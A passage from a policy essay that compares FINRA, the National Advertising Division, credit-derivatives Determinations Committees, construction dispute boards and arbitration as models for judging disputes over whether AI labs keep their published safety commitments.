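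Saad admitted what he had done, yet the case ended 14 years after his false claims. Nearly all of that time was spent on the penalty. A dispute over a capability threshold would start with facts that are much harder to establish, and it would concern a model that the lab might replace within months. Still, the procedure was fair in ways worth having. Nobody who investigated Saad voted on his guilt, and at each step the judges came from further outside the industry.

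A customer who complains to FINRA is not a party to the disciplinary case and cannot appeal if FINRA decides not to bring charges. Customers who want their money back must use FINRA's separate arbitration service. If an AI regulator copied FINRA's disciplinary procedure exactly, the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, could submit a tip but would have no further role in the case. An AI regulator should at least have to give written reasons when its staff drop a substantial complaint, and an outside official should be able to review those reasons.

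### When the members ran the police

The NASD used to own and operate Nasdaq as well as police it. Nasdaq dealers quote a price at which they will buy a share and a higher one at which they will sell it. At the time, prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Without odd eighths, the smallest gap between the two prices is a quarter of a dollar, which is worth $250 to a dealer on 1,000 shares, compared with $125 if dealers use every eighth.

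After an investigation, the SEC concluded in August 1996 that the NASD had known of evidence about this pricing convention but failed to look into it properly, and that the big dealers had too much influence over the association. The NASD enforced its rules zealously against small firms whose rapid trading cost the dealers money, but was lax when dealers refused to honour their own quotes or reported trades late.

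The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement, and to fill at least half its board from outside the industry. Its regulatory staff got sole discretion over whom to investigate and prosecute, and professional hearing officers took charge of disciplinary hearings. It also moved regulation into a separate subsidiary in 1996. It sold Nasdaq in stages between 2000 and 2006, and in 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

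The prosecutors' sole discretion over which cases to bring is the part of the model that AI labs have most reason to copy. A body controlled by labs could do as much damage through its choice of cases as by acquitting a guilty member. It might pursue a start-up over late paperwork but bring no case over a large member's safeguards, and no appeal would reveal this because there would be no case to appeal. Thomas proposes turning the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by the leading labs, into the new SRO. The NASD's history suggests that the new SRO's prosecutors would need the same sole discretion from the start.

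Separation did not end the complaints about leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Senator Elizabeth Warren among the critics who think FINRA favours the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA did not use its new power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 firms that it thought qualified. The lack of any labels is striking, though SLCG's count is hardly neutral because its clients sue brokers.

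Thomas answers that a century of scandal is an advantage, because designers of a new SRO can learn from it. For example, FINRA created its whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud. The argument is fair, but it also implies that an AI body could need scandals of its own to learn from, and Thomas himself stresses that the harms from AI may be irreversible.

### Alpine Securities and the need for an agency

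The Constitution also limits American SROs. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps control of the decisions. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the D.C. Circuit considered whether FINRA's power to expel a firm stays within that limit.

FINRA had charged Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, with offences that included raising an account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. In 2022 a hearing panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop the misconduct. Alpine appealed, which suspended the expulsion. In 2023 FINRA accused the firm of violating the order to stop and opened an expedited case, in which an expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine sued.

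In November 2024 the court ruled that Alpine would probably win on this point, and barred FINRA from expelling it through the expedited case until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The judges reasoned that an expelled firm may go out of business at once, so a later SEC ruling in its favour might be worthless. They refused to halt the proceeding and left the larger questions about FINRA's constitutionality undecided. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Later that month, in a case about telephone subsidies, it upheld the use of a private administrator because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say.

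So Congress could probably give an AI SRO power to rule on disputes, but a ruling that might destroy a company would need government review before it took effect. If a lab is about to release a dangerous model, the SRO cannot wait months for that review. A temporary hold on the model would be much less drastic than expulsion, but *Alpine* does not decide whether an SRO could impose one by itself. A careful statute would require the agency to confirm or lift each hold within a few days. Thomas gives the supervising agency the final say over enforcement for the same constitutional reason.

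The doctrine applies only to a body that exercises government power. Labs can avoid it by setting up an SRO through a private agreement, but that SRO can bind only the companies that sign the agreement.

### Hassabis's plan of July 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a Standards Body under federal oversight, paid for mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever its developer was based. It would test those models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security.

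At first, labs would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones of its own, so that labs could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among labs if the danger became serious enough.

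Hassabis borrows FINRA's funding model and federal supervision, and in the second stage he gives the body a power comparable to FINRA's control over who may trade. He leaves out the whole procedure that Saad went through. The plan says labs are "encouraged" to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research, but they face no penalty if they don't. Somebody would have to decide whether a model had passed, but Hassabis names no panel to hear appeals from a lab that contests a failed test or an outsider who contests a pass.

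The body would also judge models against its own tests, whereas the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether a lab had followed its own safety framework. A lab could pass every test and still break a promise in its framework. Common tests would give labs much less reason to write vague commitments, because they could no longer choose the threshold or its wording. But someone would still need to enforce promises about internal monitoring or research security.

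The idea won support quickly. Kahn lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who endorsed it, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic reasons for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design and which would sit under the SEC.

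### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

That government plan stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the White House had drafted an executive order but met public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The report adds that officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

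OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No launch has become public since.

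The planned work, as 李 describes it, covers four things:

- support for outside tests of models before release
- rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- guidance on how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- qualifications for independent auditors

The third item comes close to covering compliance disputes. A shared reading of "large-scale internal deployment", for example, would have prevented much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a body that explains what a promise requires may not have the power to declare that a lab broke it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the founders have not set out the authority's enforcement powers. As of September, they had not decided whether it would test models itself, who could join, or how it would divide the work with the Center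 for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests some models. 李 adds that the organisers did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments.

Without a statute, the Authority would get its powers from contracts with its members. They could promise to open their records, accept its rulings and pay its fines, and a court could enforce those promises. A lab that disliked a ruling could probably still leave, unless the contract kept it bound for a period after it gave notice or until a pending case ended.

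Antitrust law is another risk. Thomas points out that Congress's decision to create the system protects FINRA when it coordinates rival firms. An unsupervised club of competitors that delayed a rival's product would lack that protection. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law for ordering its members to cut their private wires to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member, without giving him reasons or a hearing. The missing hearing was central to the Court's reasoning. The Authority would therefore need a fair procedure to protect itself from antitrust liability.

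Some competitors already see the dominant American labs as a cartel. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, used the word in September and wrote that the real dispute was over who writes the rules and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reported membership gives the charge some force, because three companies would set the benchmarks that determine which of their rivals need an assessment.

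Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the White House accord but has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how an agency supervises an SRO. But the Force cannot issue binding decisions on appeals or approve an SRO's rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was weighing whether to give the accord legal force.

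### Rulings without penalties: the National Advertising Division

American advertising has had a roughly similar self-regulator, the National Advertising Division (NAD), since 1971. No agency oversees it and it cannot fine anyone, but it rules on disputes every week, which neither AI plan provides for.

A case usually begins when a company challenges a competitor's advertisement, though NAD can also open one itself. The burden of proof is on the advertiser, which made the claim and holds the data. NAD's lawyers read both sides' submissions and publish a decision explaining their reasoning. They may recommend that the advertiser change or drop the claim. An advertiser that disagrees can appeal to a panel of the National Advertising Review Board, normally made up of three people from advertisers, one from an agency and one member of the public. If a company refuses to take part or to comply,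 NAD refers the matter to a regulator, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate and sue over deceptive advertising.

NAD has already ruled on promises about AI. In April 2025 it found that Apple's website gave the impression that a set of AI features, including an improved Siri, was "available now" when some were not. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations.

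NAD's operator reports that well over 90% of advertisers comply. That figure somewhat overstates how well the system works, because changing a slogan is cheap and many campaigns are over by the time NAD rules. The FTC sues in few of the cases that NAD refers to it, but the possibility of a federal investigation is apparently enough to make most companies comply when they only have to edit a web page. Delaying a model could cost a lab billions of dollars, so it would take a more serious threat to make a lab do it.

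Some of that threat exists in SB 53 and in the FTC's power over deceptive claims. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) lists "inadequate safeguards" among the failings that the FTC has signalled could lead to enforcement, even without an AI-specific law. BBB National Programs runs NAD and so has an interest in promoting NAD's approach, but its central distinction is sound. It separates voluntary review, in which a lab and outsiders exchange information about a model, from accountability, which requires a standard, an independent evaluation and some way to check conduct against "stated commitments".

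The labs could therefore set up a useful tribunal without waiting for Congress. The Standards Authority could accept complaints from competitors, employees and watchdogs, require the lab to support its claim of compliance with evidence, publish a ruling, and refer any lab that defied the ruling to the attorney general, along with the case file. If the promise was outside the framework that the lab publishes under SB 53, the attorney general would have to rely on the law against deception.

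| Power | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority, as reported | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel firms to join | Yes, by law | Not at first; later a model must pass its tests before US deployment | No; membership undecided | No |
| Write binding rules | Yes, under SEC control | Sets tests; merely encourages other practices | Sets standards; their force is undecided | No; it judges whether claims are truthful and supported |
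| Demand records | Yes | Receives models, voluntarily at first | Not set out | No, but it can refer a firm that will not take part |
| Rule on disputes | Yes, after a hearing | Assesses models; no hearing described | Not set out | Yes, in writing |
| Penalise | Fines, suspensions and bars | Could keep a model off the US market in the second stage | Not set out | No |
| Outside check | SEC, then the courts | Federal oversight; no appeal described | None | The FTC and other regulators, by referral |

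### Should the last word belong to government?

In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the proposals of three lab chiefs and found that they were similar on outside testing but differed on whether the government alone should have the final say. Hassabis wanted a body like FINRA. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block releases from the start.

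In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now resemble aircraft, cars or drugs, which are essential to the economy and can kill many people if their makers are careless. He therefore proposed compulsory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in one of those areas, subject to protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The accompanying Anthropic framework also includes civil penalties for false statements and a system that assigns evaluators so that labs cannot shop for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

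Compared with the Standards Authority, this regulator would have a clear power to stop a lab, and no lab could resign from its jurisdiction. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also argues, more generally, that standards must be mandatory and that government must ultimately set them, because those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". The NASD's conduct in the 1990s supports this view.

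Recent events in Washington give reason for caution. In the summer of 2026, the government improvised restrictions on Anthropic's frontier models and then on OpenAI's. Kahn reports that the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency that cannot keep a director, or hire people who have worked at a lab, would struggle to judge the evidence in a threshold dispute.

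Aviation regulation also relies partly on industry. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and a House committee that investigated the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes found in 2020 that the agency had supervised Boeing badly under that arrangement. Aviation does address the fear of arbitrary decisions well, because pilots and airlines can appeal the suspension or revocation of their FAA certificates to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. Amodei's regulator would need a similar appeals process.

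Thomas argues for a statutory SRO because of the competitive pressure that Anthropic blamed when it dropped its promise to pause. Under compulsory common rules, a lab would no longer lose customers and investors by being more careful than its rivals. An SRO can also pay technical staff market wages, borrow experts from the labs and revise a test without an act of Congress. In Thomas's example, a lab whose model scores above a threshold for biological risk must complete further tests before release. If it releases the model without them, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the lab. If the SRO does nothing, the supervising agency can sue. The agency's power to sue matters most because it covers the failure that the SEC found at the NASD, a self-regulator that did not want to bring the case.

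Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work but worry about five parts of its design. Industry funding threatens its independence, and a majority of public members may not protect it if their own interests drift towards the industry's. Some findings would be national security secrets, and a body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies. Foreign governments might not accept an American industry's verdicts, and the public might distrust a body that ignored its worries about jobs and privacy. The body could examine only what labs chose to show it, and would have too few qualified people to do so. Finally, the science of measurement is immature.

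Their main remedy is to separate standard-writing, shared testing equipment and evaluations, so that no company's money influences the safety standards that govern it. They would also tie each lab's funding to guaranteed access, including to its unreleased models. None of their five problems is about who hears disputes. But their reasoning suggests that if the people who write a standard should not also test against it, neither group should have the final say when a lab or a critic contests the result.

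FINRA's history helps least with the problem of how few members an AI equivalent would have. FINRA can put two industry people on a panel because it has thousands of firms to draw them from, and the panelists may never deal with the accused again. In a case against Anthropic, industry panelists would come from the other five signatories of the White House accord: Google and Nvidia, which have invested in Anthropic, and Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which compete with it. Each could expect to be accused before long, and might go easy on Anthropic in the hope of the same treatment, or hard on it for commercial gain.

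Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, and concedes that such a small group concentrates power. To counter this, Thomas proposes independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. Thomas also sees a benefit in the small membership, because the public and the agency can watch a dozen labs far more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers, among whom someone like Madoff could go unnoticed. Thomas is right that this makes violations easier to detect, but it helps less with judging them. Even with independent directors on the board, a rival's employee is not a suitable judge, so an AI SRO should keep current employees of member labs off its hearing panels and use them only as expert witnesses.

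An SRO for AI labs would have few members, which would also weaken its penalties. If FINRA expels a brokerage, the customers can move to another within days. Expelling OpenAI or Google would disrupt hundreds of millions of users, so everyone involved would know it was unlikely. The SRO would need smaller sanctions that it could plausibly use, such as a hold on a single model, and a government agency prepared to act when the members would rather not.

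## Independent arbitration as a model

Labs could also send disputes to outsiders without a new regulator or legislation from Congress. In arbitration, two sides agree to accept a private adjudicator's ruling, which courts enforce. Companies routinely settle disputes over shipping, patents and construction this way. An AI lab could do the same with complaints about its safety framework, but it would have to agree to arbitration before it knew which cases it would lose.

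### Where an arbitrator's power comes from

Arbitrators have power only over people who have consented to it, usually in a contract clause that both sides signed before the dispute. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes such clauses enforceable, so a court can order an unwilling side to take part. The two sides choose the arbitrators or agree on someone else to choose them. After a hearing, the arbitrators issue a decision called an award, which a court can turn into a judgment. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries also enforce awards made abroad.

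The loser can rarely undo an award. An American court can set one aside for corruption, evident partiality or serious misconduct by the arbitrators, or because they exceeded their powers, but not for an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that parties cannot contract for wider review under the Federal Arbitration Act. These limits make arbitration quick, but they also mean that a judge will probably not correct a panel that misreads a virology test, so the panel needs technical competence from the start.

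A published safety framework contains no such consent. OpenAI issues its framework alone, and nobody else signs it. The Midas Project had no agreement with OpenAI when it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, so if it had gone to an arbitrator, OpenAI could have ignored the summons. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over the scope of its access is a much easier case for arbitration, because the two organisations made an agreement.

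An arbitration award would not bind the government either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an employee had signed an arbitration clause, but the Supreme Court let a federal agency sue the employer because the agency had not signed it. By the same reasoning, California's attorney general could probably still enforce SB 53 against a lab that had won in arbitration.

### What a lab would have to sign

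Some other fields let people bring claims under agreements they did not sign. In many investment treaties, a state offers to arbitrate with foreign investors who had no part in the treaty, and an investor accepts by filing a claim. Anyone who registers a .com address agrees to answer complaints from trademark owners they have never dealt with.

A lab could make a similar standing offer to people who think it has broken its framework. A one-sided promise may not count as a contract in American law, so it would be safer for the labs to sign an agreement with each other and with the organisation that runs the hearings. The agreement would state that complainants may enforce it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could make signing a condition of membership, much as athletes must accept the Court of Arbitration for Sport to compete.

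| Term | What the lab would agree to |
|---|---|
| Offer | Arbitrate any claim, from a listed kind of complainant, that it broke its safety framework |
| Scope | Cover every published safety commitment, in the version public when the lab acted, including promises about models it uses only internally |
| Duration | Stay bound for a fixed period, and afterwards for anything it did during that period |
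| Panel | Let an outside body appoint the arbitrators, who can proceed without the lab if it stays away |
| Evidence | Hand over the records the panel asks for, under security rules, or face adverse inferences |
| Effect | Carry out the award, and let the complainant ask a named court to enforce it |
| Publication | Accept a public ruling with reasons, in which the panel decides on redactions |

The duration clause matters most, because without it a lab could withdraw its offer on the day it decided to break a promise. But even a lab that signed every term would write its own framework, so arbitration adds little if that framework contains few or weak commitments.

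### Ruling on defaults: the Determinations Committees

Credit markets already have a private body that decides for thousands of parties at once whether a contested event has happened. A credit default swap works somewhat like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays regular fees, and the seller pays out if a named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy, a missed payment or a forced restructuring of its debts. If an auction then prices the borrower's debt at 30% of its face value, the seller of a $10 million swap pays the remaining 70%, or $7 million.

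Until 2009, each buyer and seller had to settle between themselves whether a credit event had occurred. The law firm Linklaters, which reviewed the system in *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (ISDA, 2024), explains that one refusal to pay could disrupt a whole chain of trades. Five regional Determinations Committees now decide the question, and each ruling binds every trader whose contract uses the market's standard terms. ISDA, the trade association for derivatives, stresses that it neither controls the committees' rules nor takes part in their decisions (ISDA, 2026).

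The rules allow for ten dealers, mostly big banks, and five other investors, but fewer firms want to serve. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight dealers and three investment firms as voting members in most regions from April 2026. Two clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, also belong to most committees but have no vote.

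A ruling on a credit event needs 80% of the votes. ISDA (2012) presented this threshold as a safeguard against control by either buyers or sellers of protection. With eleven members voting, nine must agree, so three dissenters can block a ruling and send the question to three outside reviewers.

Most questions never reach that stage. Linklaters counted 142 questions in five years. The committees answered about 20% of them within a week and 57% within 30 days, but a few took months.

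The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) requires outside reviewers to come from a standing list of senior barristers, judges and people with at least ten years' relevant experience. A committee cannot add anyone who works for a member firm or did so in the previous three years. If the committee cannot agree unanimously on three names, it can exclude people by an 80% vote, and the secretary draws the rest at random.

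| Business days after referral | Step |
|---|---|
| By day 4 | Reviewers meet the advocates for each side |
| By day 7 | Each side's supporters file briefs of up to 20 pages |
| Days 9 to 11 | Oral argument, if the reviewers want it |
| By day 12 | Decision |

The reviewers must choose, by majority vote, one of the submitted answers as the "better answer", and they cannot draft a compromise. Their votes and reasons go online within five hours. If they miss the deadline, a new panel starts over.

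This format would suit a dispute over what a lab's promise means, since the panel could choose between two readings. It needs more care when the dispute is over whether a model crossed a capability threshold. A panel asked to choose the better answer would probably choose the more likely one, and so apply a 50% standard without saying so. If a framework requires a safeguard when there is a 10% probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the panel has to be asked whether the probability was above 10%.

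### The Ardagh ruling

In July 2025 Ardagh, an Irish packaging group, agreed with most of its lenders to restructure its debts and give holders of its unsecured bonds shares instead. On 7 October a market participant asked whether this was a credit event for Ardagh Packaging Finance, the company that had issued the debt. Both sides accepted that carrying out the deal would involve the kind of changes that count as a credit event, but they disagreed about whether an agreement was enough while some conditions were still unmet. The exchange would eliminate the unsecured bonds, so the date of the credit event could affect which bonds counted in the auction and how much sellers had to pay.

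The European committee voted in early November and did not reach 80%. *Ardagh Packaging Finance PLC* (2026), the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' log of the case, records that the committee took the questions back to consider Ardagh's 12 November announcement that it had completed the deal, then voted again and fell short again. Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) notes that no committee had sent a question to outside reviewers in almost a decade.

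Three senior English barristers heard the case on 9 December, and their ruling came out on 15 December, about four weeks after the second vote. Under the standard terms, a restructuring counts once the borrower has agreed it with enough bondholders "to bind all holders". In the External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025), the barristers unanimously found that this test was met on 7 October. They reasoned that a majority's agreement binds the minority as soon as it is made, even if steps remain before the deal takes effect.

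Counsel for the other side had argued that holders could be bound before the deal was complete if the remaining conditions were formalities. When asked to define a formality, he described it in several ways. The reviewers replied that "a test which can be expressed in six formulations is not attractive." A lab that gave several definitions of a phrase like "large-scale internal deployment" could expect reviewers to raise the same objection.

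The speed of the process limited the evidence the reviewers could use. The two sides disagreed about whether an early or a late trigger was better for the market, and the reviewers wrote that they could not form a view without data or expert evidence. They could consider only information that was public or otherwise available to the committee before its vote, and the committee had not known which conditions were still unmet. A panel working under those limits could interpret the wording of a safety framework, but it could not determine what a model was able to do.

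The next dispute was over the payout. Arini, a hedge fund that had sold protection on Ardagh, objected to including the unsecured bonds in the auction. The Irish Times' *Hedge funds battle over CDS of Coulson’s junk-rated Ardagh* (2026) reported that payouts could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee rejected Arini's challenge on 9 January, with Citi and the fund manager Pimco dissenting, according to 9fin, a financial news service. If all eleven members voted, one more dissent would probably have sent this question to outsiders as well. The final auction terms came out on 5 March, five months after the first question.

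### Why the market is replacing its judges

The firms on the committees often own the swaps they rule on. Since 2016 they have had to declare that they have policies for handling such conflicts, and most send lawyers to the meetings instead of traders. Linklaters found broad agreement that the rulings are usually right, though many of its interviewees were committee members. It still called the conflict of interest the greatest risk in the system, because traders have to believe that members ignore their own positions.

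Adding more investors would not fix this, since investors hold swaps too. The committees also publish each firm's vote, as in the EMEA Determinations Committee's *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025). Linklaters heard that members hesitate to vote with a minority because they fear being accused of voting for their own profit. So although publishing votes deters self-interested voting, it may also keep some members from voting honestly.

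The market has been changing the system since that review:

- In 2024, a consultation found broad support for a separate governance body, fuller reasons and up to three independent members, according to BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024). The law firm Ashurst reports that the market rejected independent audits of members' compliance procedures.
- In July 2025, the committees gave control of their rules to a governance committee. Under the proposal that ISDA (2025) published, this body has no part in rulings and cannot make rule changes that might affect a live case.
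- In October 2025, the new body voted to seek an outside administrator on the premise that market participants would generally stop making the decisions, as the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *CDS GC Meeting Minutes 15 October 2025* (2025) record.
- In June 2026, ISDA announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence would be the administrator and repeated the aim of a "non-market-participant decision-making body".

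That body does not exist yet, so nobody knows how well it will work. But these committees had conflict-of-interest rules and an 80% threshold, and the market mostly accepted their rulings. After more than fifteen years, the industry still decided to move away from judging itself. Labs that set up a tribunal now could skip the stage of judging themselves.

Independence may still be hard to find. S&P Global has a seat on the governance committee. Linklaters wrote the 2024 review and drafted the latest rule changes in *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026). Its lawyers also argued the losing side in Ardagh in *Written Materials in Support of the “No” Position* (Weiniger, Firth and colleagues, 2025). None of this is evidence of misconduct, but the same few firms fill several roles even in credit derivatives, a much older field than AI evaluation.

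### Construction boards that start before the quarrel

The Ardagh reviewers had no background in the dispute when they took it up. Builders, by contrast, often appoint their adjudicators on the first day of a project. If a contractor hits unexpected rock, the contractor and the client who may have to pay for it need an answer while work continues. The second bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado had such a panel in 1975, and dispute boards have since become common on large projects.

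FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts for such work. Under its 2017 editions, the client and the contractor jointly appoint a board of one or three people at the start and share the cost equally. Members follow the project's progress and normally visit the site every 70 to 140 days. If both sides ask, the board can give an informal opinion before a disagreement becomes a formal dispute.

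When either side refers a dispute, the board has 84 days to decide, unless both sides agree to a different period. Both sides must comply with the decision at once, even if one objects, until an arbitrator rules otherwise. A side that objects within 28 days can later have an arbitrator decide the dispute afresh. If neither side objects in that time, the decision becomes final.

A lab could use both services. OpenAI first explained what it meant by its misalignment safeguards in the report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. With a standing board, it could have asked for an opinion weeks earlier, when the answer could still have changed the release. If a dispute arose, the board could require a safeguard while a full tribunal examined whether the model had crossed a threshold. Unlike the advice of Anthropic's outside reviewers, the board's ruling would bind the lab until somebody overturned it.

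A provisional ruling has little effect if the loser can ignore it. In 2008 a dispute board ordered PGN, Indonesia's state gas company, to pay a pipeline contractor about $17.3 million. PGN objected and did not pay. The contractor had to go through two arbitrations, and in 2015 Singapore's highest court upheld the order to pay. FIDIC has since changed its terms so that a party can take a refusal to comply straight to arbitration. A lab's contract would need the same clause, because even a delay of several months could outlast the model.

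The harder problem is that the two sides of a building contract choose and pay for the board together, while a safety framework has only one side, the lab. If the lab alone chose and paid for the board, the board would be another internal committee. Someone else, perhaps a government office or a group of nonprofits, would have to fill the client's role.

Boards also need experts, who are scarce. Separate three-member boards for the six companies that signed the White House accord would need 18 experts, each following one lab for years and getting to know its staff. A single shared board would need fewer experts and would judge similar cases more consistently, but it would know each lab less well and would hold several competitors' secrets.

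### What repeat players gain

All of these bodies depend on who picks the adjudicators. A repeat player, a party that appears in case after case, can learn how each arbitrator tends to rule. The best evidence on how much this knowledge helps comes from disputes between American brokers and their customers, which FINRA handles by arbitration. FINRA draws up a random list of arbitrators, each side strikes some names and ranks the others, and the remaining arbitrator with the best combined rank gets the case. Arbitrators earn fees only for the cases they hear.

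Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, examined 4,699 such cases from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others in similar cases at the same place and time. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded customers 14 percentage points less of what they claimed, which is $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

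For 536 cases, the data also included the original lists, so the arbitrators the parties picked could be compared with those they passed over. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were roughly 50% more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. Because the lists were random, differences between cases cannot easily explain the gap.

A simplified example shows how knowledge produces this result. Ten arbitrators are ranked from 1, the friendliest to the firm, to 10, the friendliest to the customer, and each side strikes four. If both sides know the order, the firm strikes 7 to 10, the customer strikes 1 to 4, and the remaining two average 5.5. If the customer strikes at random, the remaining arbitrators all fall between 1 and 6, and their expected average drops to 3.5, even before the firm ranks them.

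Other findings fit this explanation. Customers whose lawyers specialised in these cases got arbitrators about 8 points more generous than customers without a lawyer did. When FINRA limited the number of strikes in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

Arbitrators who want work also have a reason to lean towards the side that knows their record. In a model Egan and colleagues fitted to the data, taking the choice of arbitrator away from both parties would raise the average award by $60,000, and about 40% of that gain comes from removing this incentive for all arbitrators in the pool. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards by $45,000, because each appointment would be worth more to them. These dollar figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the 50% gap.

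Evidence from employment disputes is more mixed. Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) covers 1,213 awards from 2003 to 2007 under agreements that employers wrote.

| Type of case | Employees who won anything |
|---|---|
| Employer appeared once in the data | 31.6% |
| Employer appeared more than once | 16.9% |
| Repeat employer, arbitrator who heard only one of its cases | 18.6% |
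| Repeat employer, arbitrator who heard several of its cases | 12.0% |

Large employers may win more often because they treat staff better, settle strong claims early or hire better lawyers, as Colvin acknowledges. But those reasons do not easily explain why employees win less often before an arbitrator the employer has used repeatedly, which suggests either bias or skilful choice of arbitrators. A later study of 2,802 awards, *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, again found that employers with more cases did better. However, Disputing's *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* summarises research in which the most frequent employers won more often but using the same arbitrator again made no difference. There is therefore good evidence that employers with more cases have an advantage, but weaker evidence that arbitrators favour their regular customers.

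The same few AI labs would appear in every case, so every arbitrator would know whose goodwill future appointments depended on. An engineer who complained once would, like FINRA's customers, know less about the arbitrators than the other side did. A watchdog that filed every year would also get to know the arbitrators, and if both sides are well informed, competition for work gives arbitrators a reason to be neutral.

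The obvious remedy is to have an outside body, such as a science academy or a court, choose the roster of arbitrators, and to assign cases by lot. Either side could remove an arbitrator only by proving a conflict of interest. But the parties would lose their say in who hears the case, and many are willing to arbitrate only because they have that say. A random draw might also assign a dispute about cyberattacks to a virologist. Separate rosters for each subject would prevent mismatches but make each pool smaller.

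Ties to the industry shrink the pool further. About 40% of FINRA's arbitrators had worked in securities. Egan and colleagues found that those who had faced customer complaints tended to award less, and those who had been fired by a firm tended to award more. Someone who left a lab in protest may be no more neutral than someone who still owns its shares. A three-year bar like the one for Ardagh's reviewers would exclude many people who can read a training log, so the panel may have to consist mostly of lawyers and retired judges, with technical experts advising them publicly.

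### Who may bring a claim

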